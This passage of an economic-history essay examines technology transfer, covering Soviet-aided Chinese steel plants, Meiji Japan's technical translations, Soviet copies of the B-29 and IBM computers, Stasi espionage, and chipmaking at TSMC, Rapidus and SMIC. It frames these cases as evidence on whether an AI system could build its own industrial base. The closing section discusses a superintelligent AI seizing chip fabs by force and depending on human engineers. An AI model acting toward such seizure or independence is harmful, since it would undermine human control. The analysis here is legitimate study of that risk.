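| Machines only | 91 | Tangshan | The experts had to go home before they got there | Workers copying Soviet designs without thinking, and enormous waste |
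| Neither | 115 | Taiyuan | A fire destroyed the furnace before delivery | Equipment typical of the 1930s |

While they waited, all the plants ran on old Chinese equipment. Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups had similar output, productivity and workforces before the transfers, and their output had followed similar trends for five years. The groups were equally close to coal, and the government did not later favour any of them with extra inputs or loans. These checks make it unlikely that the Soviet Union had helped the best plants first, though they can't exclude every hidden difference.

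The new machines alone made no significant difference for the first two years. By the seventh year, plants that received only machines were producing 12 percent more steel than plants that received neither machines nor training. That advantage then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer detectable. Plants that received both were 7.9 percent ahead of the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 percent ahead after 20 and 48.7 percent ahead after 40.

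Giorcelli and Li note in an earlier summary that the Soviet machines had a working life of about twenty years, so it isn't surprising that their benefit ended then. The trained plants did better because they could replace the machines. Part of their training had encouraged them to set up their own research laboratories. In the 1960s and 1970s, they developed a new process that blows oxygen through molten iron, and adopted furnaces that cast steel continuously. They also opened technical schools, which mattered when the Cultural Revolution closed much of China's higher education. Plants that had received only machines were no more likely to make these changes than plants that had received nothing.

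This is good evidence that machines are not decisive, at least over periods longer than a machine's life. It also supports the version of the objection based on trained people. But no plant received the training without the machines, so the comparison doesn't show what trained people could have done with the old equipment.

Manchuria, in north-eastern China, had come closer to that situation a few years earlier. After the war the Soviet army carried off machinery from the region's Japanese-built factories, and by 1946 steelmaking capacity had fallen by 50 to 100 percent. China employed some of the Japanese engineers who had stayed, but still turned to the Soviet Union for machines and expertise. Civil war and the engineers' departure by 1953 make it hard to say how much they would have rebuilt without Soviet help.

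### What the survivors still had

None of these groups had to start from nothing. About 80 percent of the Japanese cities in Davis and Weinstein's data, holding 37 percent of the urban population, were almost untouched, so the bombed cities could trade with them. Vietnam's government put extra investment into heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s, and foreign donors helped later. The bombed places also kept, or soon regained, a state that could enforce rules and organize rebuilding.

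Both studies also compare places within one country, so they cannot detect a loss that every place shared. Miguel and Roland point out that income per person in 2005 was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, which had escaped the war. However, many other differences between the two countries could explain that gap.

The Chinese steel plants had less outside help. After 1960, a Western embargo forced China to rely almost entirely on its own resources until about 1978, and the trained plants still improved. But they had more than 2,200 domestic suppliers and a government that badly wanted steel. They also could not go bankrupt, because they were state-owned plants in a planned economy, so badly run plants may have stayed in the comparison longer than they would have in a market.

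The recoveries don't refute the claim about time. Fifteen or 20 years is quick compared with the half-century over which German departments failed to recover, but it would be a long delay for an AI system that needed its own industrial base. The recoveries could also have been faster, because their speed depended on how much people chose to invest and where they wanted to live.

### If AI could supply the skill

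Soviet experts were scarce, and many had to learn the new machines themselves before they could teach anyone else. Copies of an AI system that had mastered the same material could have advised all 304 plants at once, in Chinese. Much of that material was codified knowledge, including mathematics, chemistry, statistical quality control and methods of planning that the Soviet Union had taken from the United States. One sampling procedure, which workers might have learned from a good manual, cut the time needed to find the composition of hot metal from 50 minutes to two.

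It is hard to tell whether manuals would have been enough. The machinery came with blueprints, which were not enough for the plants that received only machines, but the experts took their technical materials home when they left. The training also changed what whole workforces did each day. At the end of a shift, for example, workers inspected the machines and handed them to the next shift in good order. Advice doesn't guarantee such habits. In the Active Site trial, similarly, most novices who had a correct plan for the DNA task failed to carry it out. An AI system would probably need some authority over the work, or robots to do it.

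If AI supplied the skill, the past would be a poor guide to which input is harder to replace, because machines would then be the scarce one. In the development accounting formula, getting ten times the output from the same machines takes about 32 times the human capital, since 32^(2/3) is about 10. If skill is a worse substitute for machines than the formula assumes, 32 times would not be enough.

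The steel plants also suggest that the benefits of skill could arrive slowly. Much of the trained plants' later lead depended on new equipment, which they had to pay for. A continuous casting furnace cost about 44 million yuan. Giorcelli and Li estimate that a plant could keep, on average, between 7.7 and 18.1 million yuan of its profits each year. Even a plant whose engineers knew exactly what to build therefore needed about two and a half to six years of retained profits to buy one furnace.

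## How far have books, copying and espionage carried countries that were behind?

Until 1960, China's steelmakers had a foreign government that wanted to teach them. Many other countries that tried to catch up had less help and relied more on what they could read, copy or steal. Their cases test the transfer claim directly, because codified knowledge sometimes reached them without many of the people who had produced it.

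### Japan's technical library

The strongest evidence that text can transfer industrial power comes from Japan in the Meiji period (1868–1912). Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages for books on industry, agriculture, commerce and applied science. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic.

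Japanese readers were little better off, and their language had no words for the steam engine, the railway or the telegraph. American envoys brought a working locomotive and a telegraph in 1854, but for years afterwards Japanese gained only about 100 new words a year. The government then set up the Institute of Barbarian Books to compile English–Japanese dictionaries. Its translators built technical terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, so the telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". After a much larger dictionary came out in 1871, the language gained more than 1,000 words a year.

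The state also paid for much of the translation. Private publishers had little reason to do so, because a rival could paraphrase a translated manual and sell it. Government employees made up 74 percent of the people known to have translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. The national library's collection of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. In 1870, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese had in 1890.

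Ishikawa Masatatsu, who set up Japan's first cotton spinning mill, had none of this. Ishikawa could read Dutch but not English, and it took a year to get one English book on spinning translated into Dutch. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord hired Ishikawa as an adviser.

Until 1883, manufactured goods made up at most about a quarter of Japan's exports, with no upward trend. Their share tripled between 1883 and 1896, then stayed around 60 percent until the Second World War. No other region in the data had a comparable rise.

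### Did the books cause the growth?

Books and exports might have increased together for some other reason, so Juhász and colleagues looked at which industries grew. If the books mattered, the gains should have been largest in industries where British inventors had written down many new methods. They measured this by comparing 460 technical manuals in English, sorted by industry, with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852.

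1. They turned each set of texts into a long list of numbers, one for every word or two-word phrase. A term gets a high number if it is frequent in that set but rare in the others.
2. They then calculated how closely the list for each industry's manuals, M, matched the list for the patents, P:

relevance = (P · M) / (|P| |M|)

The top line multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the lists, so long books don't score higher just for being long. Suppose there were only three terms, "spindle", "steam engine" and "hearth", and the patents scored 3, 4 and 0. Yarn manuals scoring 4, 3 and 0 would have a relevance of 24/25, or 0.96, and charcoal manuals scoring 0, 3 and 4 would have a relevance of 12/25, or 0.48. With the full vocabulary, relevance is much lower, from 0.146 for textile yarn to about 0.007 for charcoal. The measure doesn't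 depend on what Japan chose to translate, which matters because translators may have favoured industries that were already doing well.

In Japan, exports grew about 12 percentage points a year faster in an industry one standard deviation higher on this measure of patent relevance, between the early 1880s and the years just before 1910. Its productivity grew about 1.2 points a year faster. Export growth of 12 percent a year multiplies exports by 17 over 25 years, though many of these industries started from almost nothing. Patent relevance accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth among the 71 Japanese industries, so much else mattered too.

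| Regions | Yearly export growth in an industry with relevance one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Japan | 12 points faster |
| All other regions together | 3 points slower |
| Other regions, speaking none of the four main languages | 7 points slower |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | about 1 point faster |

Outside Japan, regions with access to the books did much better in these industries than regions without it, but mainly because they avoided a decline. The timing also fits. From 1875 to 1880, Japan's exports grew more slowly in the high-relevance industries, as they did in much of Asia. The relationship reversed around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895. By then Japan had been open to trade for 37 years, and most of its big reforms, including those of the courts, were two decades old.

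Books were not the only channel. The government sent students and officials abroad and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, whom one official called "live machines" and who provided 9,506 person-years of training. A Scottish engineer, Henry Dyer, ran a new engineering college where students learned in English and spent long periods working in mines and factories. Hiring of foreigners peaked by 1875, well before exports took off, but their students would have needed years to reach positions of influence. Large cotton mills trained workers mostly with translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machinery, so at least some of the text described equipment the mills could buy.

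Juhász and colleagues conclude that codification was probably necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient. They use China to show that it was not sufficient. China's technical books increased from about 1,000 in 1950 to over 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet income per person in 1961 was barely above its 1950 level, and sustained fast growth began only after 1976. They blame Mao's policies. It is harder to show that codification was necessary, because countries without the books also lacked other things that Japan had. In 1884, for example, Japan raised about eight times as much tax per person as China did, and could afford schools as well as translators.

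Even so, this is substantial evidence against a strong transfer claim. Many Japanese manufacturers seem to have needed information that was already in print. A language model can provide such information in almost any language, but most countries now have far more technical text than Japan had in 1870, so they may gain less from it.

Some knowledge is easier to put into words than other knowledge. In *Spinning the Web*, Juhász and Steinwender (2018) found that the telegraph increased nineteenth-century trade in intermediate cotton goods more than in finished ones, because buyers could describe what they wanted in a telegram without inspecting a sample. Production technology also spread, partly through imported machinery.

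### Copying a bomber

When a foreign owner refuses to sell a machine, a country may still get hold of one and take it apart. During the Second World War, the United States turned down three Soviet requests for its most advanced bomber, the B-29. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok, and the Soviet Union kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft and have it in production within two years.

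According to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart, measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and produced 40,000 drawings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) dates the first copy, called the Tu-4, to February 1947 and its first flight to May. The Soviet Union built about 850.

Units of measurement caused more trouble than a simple conversion would suggest. The B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills could not make sheet to that thickness. Engineers had to work out how strong each piece needed to be, then choose a slightly thicker or thinner sheet. They used thicknesses from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres, yet the finished aircraft weighed only about 1 percent more than the original. (The two histories disagree about whether Tupolev's team converted the drawings to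 metric units.)

Tupolev mobilized 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. Some parts were close to what Soviet industry already made, so not every organization had to learn new processes. The engine is the best example. Soviet firms had built versions of the American company Wright's engines under licence for years, and a descendant of these could replace the Wright engine in the B-29. Other suppliers had to work out the composition of unfamiliar plastics, fabrics and lubricants. Soviet factories managed to copy the remote-control system for aiming the guns, although it used intricate switches and other parts they had never made. They could not make the enormous tyres, so Soviet agents bought some on the war surplus market in the West. At the first assembly plant, in Kazan, thousands of workers had to learn new skills.

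This was a remarkable success, but the country that achieved it already had one of the world's largest aircraft industries, which had just supplied it in a war. It also used methods that few other countries could use. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* describes people working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, under the threat of exile to Siberia.

How much time the Soviet Union saved by copying the B-29 is uncertain. Tupolev had begun designing a long-range bomber in January 1945 and believed it could outperform the B-29 in range and load, but Stalin cancelled the project. The early Tu-4 copies had overheating engines and failing propellers, as the early B-29s had. Historians often estimate that intelligence saved the Soviet atomic project between one and two years.

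By the time the Tu-4 was in service in large numbers, jets were making it obsolete, and the Soviet air force had begun dismantling the fleet by 1954. The project's lasting benefit was probably to the industry that built the plane. Both histories credit the project with modernizing Soviet aviation, and Air & Space Forces Magazine includes even the smallest parts suppliers. Manufacturers gained know-how from building the copy that they had not gained from having the three American aircraft.

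### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union had less success copying computers. According to *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025), which draws on declassified archives, Soviet leaders accepted by 1967 that their earlier measures had failed and that the gap with advanced countries was still growing. They chose to copy American models and ignored other options from leading scientists.

The Soviet Union modeled its Ryad series on IBM's System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, and planned to make the two compatible. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), using a proven design would avoid years of costly development, and the new machines could use IBM's large library of software.

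However, Soviet factories were not ready. In 1967 they were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits, the chips that each machine needed in large numbers, and their magnetic disk technology was at an early stage. The Soviet Union brought in five East European countries to help, and Soviet sources said that 300,000 people were working on the programme, compared with about 172,000 in the entire American computer industry. By 1973 Ryad was at least three years behind schedule. Planners had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but the CIA expected only a few hundred.

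| Component | Needed for 3,000 small Ryad systems a year | Estimated Soviet output in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Magnetic memory cores | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
| Magnetic disk units | 10,000 | negligible |

The military and other computer makers also wanted the best circuits. The CIA thought access to IBM machines had probably made it easier to build a prototype but had not reduced the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

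Seven years later, the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents, both public and proprietary, had helped the copiers more than captured or purchased hardware had. This is further evidence that codified knowledge matters, but the report also described what the documents left out.

- IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of software, depended on the speed of IBM's own circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so the microcode was almost useless and the Soviet engineers had to write their own.
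- Western publications had praised circuit boards with many layers. The designers of one large Ryad model used twelve layers. American designers typically used no more than four on comparable boards, because each extra layer led to more faulty boards, and Soviet readers may not have realized that enthusiasm had cooled.
- Copying IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. The analysts blamed differences in hardware, the tedium of the work and a lack of skill in testing large programs, which they said was hard to acquire from reading.

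Results also varied between countries that had the same models to copy. An East German Ryad machine could run an unmodified IBM operating system, and the workmanship of its circuit boards was close to Western standards. In Hungary, a comparable attempt to run an IBM program on a smaller Ryad machine failed.

IBM kept developing new computers while the Soviet bloc copied its older ones. IBM first produced the System/360 in 1964–65, and the first models of Ryad, the bloc's copy, went into production in 1972, seven or eight years later. IBM's next family, the System/370, appeared in 1970–71. Soviet and East European factories were only beginning to produce their counterpart around 1979–80, about nine years later. The CIA forecast that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

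Copying may not have caused this. The gap was already growing before the decision to copy, and nobody knows how an independent design would have done with the same shortages of circuits and disks. The CIA also thought that following IBM had removed many of the risks and sometimes saved time and labour.

### The Stasi's informants

East German engineers also had help from spies. Between 1970 and 1989 the Stasi, the East German security ministry, received 189,725 pieces of information from its foreign intelligence sources, and a database of them survived the end of the regime. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the spying was worth.

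Stasi officers had tagged each item with keywords, so Glitz and Meyersson could match it to one or more industries. They calculated each industry's total factor productivity (TFP) in East and West Germany, then tested whether the gap narrowed more in industries that had recently received more information. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe how they allowed for each side's research and for how far behind the East had started.

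In that version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information narrowed the gap in the logarithm of TFP by 6.9 percentage points. The Stasi might have targeted industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson ran two tests. One used only information from informants who were already in place at the start, and the other looked at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects. The information also had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other rich countries, as one would expect if the effect came from spying for the East.

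Their final estimate is that without industrial espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the East had been at 40 percent of the Western level, it would have been at about 35 percent without the espionage. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the 2017 version of the paper put the loss at 6.3 percentage points on a productivity gap of 189 percent.

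A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so a large archive of stolen documents may be worth little more than a small one if both contain the important documents. Information helped most in sectors already close to the West German frontier. Electronics, the most heavily targeted sector, is a partial exception. It was very far behind, but the 2017 estimates suggest that its productivity gap of 416 percent would have been 562 percent without spying.

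Spying also tended to displace East Germany's own research, which Glitz and Meyersson measured using patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work they discuss, considered the whole programme a failure because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness science needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success on balance, because the productivity gains remain after they account for research. Both views fit an East German economy that benefited from stolen information but stayed well behind.

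It is hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* points out that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, and that spying has changed a great deal since. The embargo probably made stolen information more valuable, because firms could not buy the product or hire a Western consultant instead.

### Who can use a copy, and for how long?

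Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity. It includes literacy, scientific training and experience with similar technology, and it explains much of the pattern in these cases. Japan built up schools and an engineering profession along with its library. Tupolev could send a part to a factory that already made something similar. The Stasi's information was most useful to industries that had nearly caught up, probably because their engineers could tell which details mattered and their suppliers could act on them.

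This makes it difficult to say how much the text itself contributed. The same document can be very useful in one country and useless in another, just as the Soviet machines in China's steel plants brought lasting gains only where workers had also been trained. A model trained on all available text has some of the capacity needed to use a document, since it can interpret it and connect it with others, but it has suppliers only if someone provides them.

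The leader also keeps improving its products while the copier works. Suppose copying a product takes seven years, and the copier starts on the leader's newest model as soon as it finishes the last one. Even a perfect copy is then seven years out of date when it is finished, and fourteen years out of date when the next copy replaces it. To catch up, the copier has to copy faster or start designing its own products. Chinese makers of lithography machines, which print computer chips, face the same difficulty.

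The delay matters much less when the technology has matured. The patents in the study of Japan dated from 1780 to 1852, so Japanese manufacturers were learning methods that were already decades old. Juhász and colleagues note that by 1910 Japan's modern textile mills got nearly as much output from each unit of capital as British mills did. Bombers and computers changed too quickly for countries that copied them to catch up in this way.

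AI could reduce T by interpreting documents and rewriting software quickly. The CIA gave tedium as one reason for the slow work on IBM's operating systems, and with AI that would hardly matter. But much of Ryad's delay came from factories that could not make enough good circuits and disks. Faster reading would have shortened that part of the delay only if it had also helped the factories improve.

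## Why is leading-edge chipmaking so hard to reproduce in a new place?

The Soviet copies of IBM's computers fell behind partly because factories could not make enough good chips. Chips are still among the hardest products to copy, and advanced AI runs on them.

### Hundreds of steps in a row

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. It builds up dozens of patterned layers, and for each one the machines go through a similar cycle:

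1. They coat the wafer with a thin film and then with a light-sensitive material called resist.
2. A lithography machine projects the pattern for that layer onto the resist.
3. A chemical washes away part of the resist, and etching removes the film underneath the gaps.
4. Other machines add atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and measure the result.

The lowest layers form transistors, and the upper layers form the wires that connect them. After about three months the wafer is ready for testing, cutting and packaging.

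Yield is the share of chips that work. If making a chip takes n steps and each step independently leaves a fraction p of the chips undamaged, the yield is pⁿ.

| Success rate of each step | Yield after 500 steps | Yield after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 90% |

With 500 steps, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent gives 57 percent more working chips from the same machines. Real faults are not independent, since a machine that drifts out of adjustment can ruin every wafer that passes through it. Size matters too. If faults land at random with a density of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A escapes them all with probability e^(−AD). At 0.1 faults per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90 percent, and an AI chip of eight has 45 percent. (Designers can save some large chips by switching off the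 faulty part.)

A low yield is also hard to diagnose, because the cause may be in any of several hundred steps and the final test may come weeks after the damage. Luuk's model of slow experiments fits this kind of diagnosis well.

### Tin droplets, mirrors and gas

The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that print with it. In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng describes the light source, which fires 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits each one twice with a carbon dioxide laser supplied by Trumpf, turning it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which Zeiss polishes almost to the level of single atoms. Each mirror absorbs around 30 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent remains after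 ten reflections.

According to dnhkng, ASML spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and it relies on over 5,000 suppliers. Anyone copying TSMC's factory would therefore also have to copy ASML, Trumpf and Zeiss, or persuade them to sell their equipment.

Fabs also consume hundreds of specialty chemicals and gases. In April 2026, during trouble in the Middle East, TSMC warned investors on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that some of these would probably cost more. It expected no interruption because it buys helium and hydrogen from several regions and keeps a reserve. Chipmakers can sometimes withstand the loss of a concentrated supply. Before 2022, Ukraine produced roughly half the world's chip-grade neon, and when the war cut that off, chipmakers got by with stocks, recycling and other producers.

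### Copying what nobody understands

More than half of TSMC's employees have at least a master's degree, according to the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines, and the company tracks its trade secrets and rewards the employees who develop them. But a practice at the American chipmaker Intel suggests that people cannot write down everything that makes a chip factory work.

In the 1980s, Intel found that a process that worked well in one fab often gave poor yields in another. It responded with a policy called Copy Exactly. Engineers at the new site reproduce the original fab's machines, settings, suppliers, plumbing and training, and they may not change anything without approval, even to improve it.

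Copy Exactly makes sense if nobody can say for certain which details matter. Collins's laser builders failed because a wire was the wrong length, and no diagram gave the right one. Under Copy Exactly, the wire would have been the right length even if nobody at either site knew why. The policy can transfer know-how that nobody has recognized yet, which counts against the view that such knowledge can't be transferred. But it requires a working fab to measure, suppliers who will sell the same machines, and staff who know the original. An outsider with only a complete set of documents would have none of these.

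### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona project is an example of a firm taking its own know-how to a new place. The company chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion project. Two years later, it announced two fabs for about $40 billion, with production to start in 2024 and 2026 (TSMC, 2022).

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips in large numbers since late 2024, using a process called N4, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). (Names such as N4, or "4-nanometre", label a generation of technology and are not measurements of the chip.) TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* gives nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan, and mentions labour problems and rising costs. But construction began in 2021, so this took about three and a half years. The longer figure better fits the time since the project was announced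 in 2020.

At TSMC's Arizona fab, training the staff took time, as did constructing the building. American engineers spent 12 to 18 months training in Taiwan, dnhkng writes. The results seem good. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) cites a Tom's Hardware report that yields on the process match Taiwan's, though TSMC does not publish the figure. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026.

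In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's Arizona operation earned just under NT$19 billion on revenue of more than NT$40 billion, about 3 percent of the company's sales (何, 2026, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*). Some of the AI chips made there still go back to Taiwan for packaging. The cost of moving is tolerable, since TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, currently around 67 percent, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later.

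TSMC still starts each new process in Taiwan. On the April call, it said that a new generation of chips needs close contact with its research staff. Law is another reason. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* reported that Taiwan's parliament voted in 2025 to keep the company's most advanced process from going abroad. So Arizona is good evidence that a firm can move a process it has already mastered, but weaker evidence on whether it could develop one there.

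### Rapidus in Japan

Rapidus, a state-backed company founded in 2022, is trying to make 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido, though it had never made chips before. It estimated that it would need about 5 trillion yen, or more than $30 billion. It licensed the process from IBM, which had demonstrated it in a laboratory but never used it for mass production. Rapidus therefore resembles the people who tried to learn to build a laser from someone who had never built one, except that IBM's engineers had made working transistors.

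Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025. By July 2026 it had EUV equipment running and about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to buying in volume (James 2026, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). Its transistors work, but it is reportedly having trouble making working cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor (Shilov 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*).

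A working memory is much harder to make than a working transistor, because almost all of its cells have to work. In July 2026, TSMC reported that close to 90 percent of its 256-megabit SRAM test arrays worked in A14, the generation after 2-nanometre, two years before volume production. Each array has about 268 million cells, usually of six transistors each. If the arrays had no spare cells, a 90 percent yield would mean roughly one bad cell in 2.5 billion.

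Rapidus told EconoTimes that its schedule was unchanged and its research details were confidential (*Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). In December, however, Faisal relayed a Nikkei Asia report of a partial delay (*Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026). Standard chips are still due between October 2027 and March 2028, but the chips for AI data centres will come in fiscal 2028 or later.

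### SMIC and China's lithography machines

SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has plenty of experience and domestic customers, but export controls stop it from buying EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. With these it made a 7-nanometre-class chip for a Huawei phone released in 2023. A DUV machine has to expose the finest layers several times, which adds steps. If each step succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, going from 500 steps to 600 would lower the yield from 61 to 55 percent, and every wafer would take longer. SMIC does not publish its yields. It spent about $7.3 billion on plant and equipment in 2024, and most of the chips it makes are older types.

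China is also trying to replace the machines. A state-backed company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image with a film of water, and SMIC should receive some of the first in 2026, according to a report from The Information relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The article contrasts this with a June forecast by the AI Futures Project that commercial-scale production would not begin before the mid-2030s. The forecast may still be right about scale, since *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130.

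EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that generates EUV light. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but it had made none by August 2026. Recruiting engineers brings in their know-how, much as Samuel Slater brought cotton spinning to Rhode Island, but it does not bring in suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines.

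A separate start-up, Langdao Silex, has shown a light source. It says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the light source performs far below what a fab needs, and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Those experts may be too pessimistic, since they work in South Korea, which competes with China in chips, and outsiders underestimated the DUV programme. But Langdao Silex has shown only one part of the machine.

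| | TSMC in Arizona | Rapidus | SMIC and Chinese toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Its own, proven in mass production | Licensed, never mass-produced | Own experience and recruited engineers |
| EUV machines | Can buy them | Can buy them | Cannot buy them |
| Cost | $265 billion planned for 12 facilities | About 5 trillion yen, by an early estimate | $7.3 billion spent by SMIC in 2024 |
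| Output in late 2026 | Over 100 million chips a year for Apple | Pilot line only | 7-nanometre-class chips; five lithography machines a year |
| Yield | Reportedly equal to Taiwan's | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Next milestone | 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027 | Standard chips by March 2028 | Working chips from an EUV machine, date uncertain |

### What caused the delays

TSMC had the tools, experience and customers, so labour and permits are the most likely causes of the delays in Arizona. TSMC broke ground on its third fab there in April 2025, earlier than planned, after talks with the government about faster permits. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025) says that approval of an air permit allowed construction to start.

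But schedules also depend partly on company decisions. TSMC postponed production at its second Arizona fab from 2026 to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October it moved the date up again, to the third quarter, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). Some of the wait was harder to shorten. Workers finished the building in 2025, leaving about two years to install the machines, get them to produce good chips consistently and let customers test their designs.

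Rapidus can buy the tools and has government money, but it mainly lacks experience. Its shortage of committed customers makes this worse, because its engineers learn by running wafers and have less reason to run them without orders. Customers want to see good yields before they commit. An AI developer that needed chips for its own data centres could break this cycle by placing the first large order, though it would have to accept bad chips for a while.

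SMIC's main problem is a lack of tools. More experience helps it get more out of its older DUV machines, but doesn't give them the capabilities of EUV machines.

TSMC's own behaviour suggests that it regards experience as the scarcest of these. In October 2026 it was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build. It was open to different forms of partnership, but insisted on running the plant itself. (TSMC has an obvious commercial interest in saying that nobody else can.)

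### How much AI helps so far

Jones says fabs use AI mainly to tune each machine, with software that combines measurements and physical simulations. Engineers can link these models into a "digital twin" of the whole process. Jones does not quantify the gain.

Most of the published improvements are in chip design and in preparing the patterns. Nvidia said in 2024 that its processors sped up the pattern calculations by 40 to 60 times, and that generative AI then doubled that speed. Google DeepMind reported the same year that its AlphaChip system laid out one of Google's AI chips with wiring about 6 percent shorter than in human experts' layouts, though other researchers have disputed how well the method compares with existing software. These savings are useful, but they apply to computation done before a wafer enters the fab.

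The yield formula gives a rough idea of how much yield better process control could add. If each step in a 500-step process succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, halving the faults raises a fab's yield from 61 to 78 percent. For a fab already at 99.99 percent, it raises the yield only from 95 to 97.5 percent. AI could therefore raise yields most at a newcomer such as Rapidus, but TSMC has far more data to train it on.

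AI has not yet made the whole process quick, even at TSMC, which uses it heavily. C.C. Wei, the company's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that there are "no shortcuts" and that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years.

### Would AI still need people to make its chips?

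In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI would depend on human-run chipmaking for at least 10 to 20 years. It could design better chips, but it would still need fabs, ASML's machines and engineers whose skills nobody has written down. If it seized the fabs by force, those engineers could stop helping. This is the most concrete version of the objection about capital, because it concerns the hardware that AI runs on.

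In an older essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern argues that if all the fabs disappeared while research continued, the knowledge would be "sterile", and people could make chips only in small batches by hand. Gwern thought governments could slow the growth of computing power by regulating fabs, since so few companies own them and each plant costs so much. That cost has risen from about $2 billion in 2004 to $22 billion per facility in TSMC's Arizona plans.

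The evidence for unwritten skill is weaker than dnhkng suggests. The essay compares TSMC with Samsung, which uses the same ASML machines. It cites second-hand figures that put Samsung's yield on 3-nanometre chips at around 50 percent in 2025, and TSMC's at more than 90 percent. But Samsung had a similar problem with its 5- and 4-nanometre chips, which SemiWiki reports it has since apparently fixed. That took years, but Samsung did not need TSMC's help to do it.

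dnhkng also claims that TSMC's process knowledge exists in no database, but a fab's machines record temperatures, timings and faults for every wafer. Elsewhere dnhkng praises Amazon's logistics systems for learning tacit knowledge from this kind of data. An AI system with access to a fab's records might do the same, and the fab's owners have good commercial reasons to grant that access. Outsiders would not have the records, so this weakens the argument only where an AI system already has access.

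If the supply of new chips stopped, AI could keep running for years on the chips already in data centres. SMIC has also shown that a country can make usable processors without EUV, though they cost more and use more power. But an AI system that lost its supply of new chips could no longer grow quickly or replace chips as they failed.

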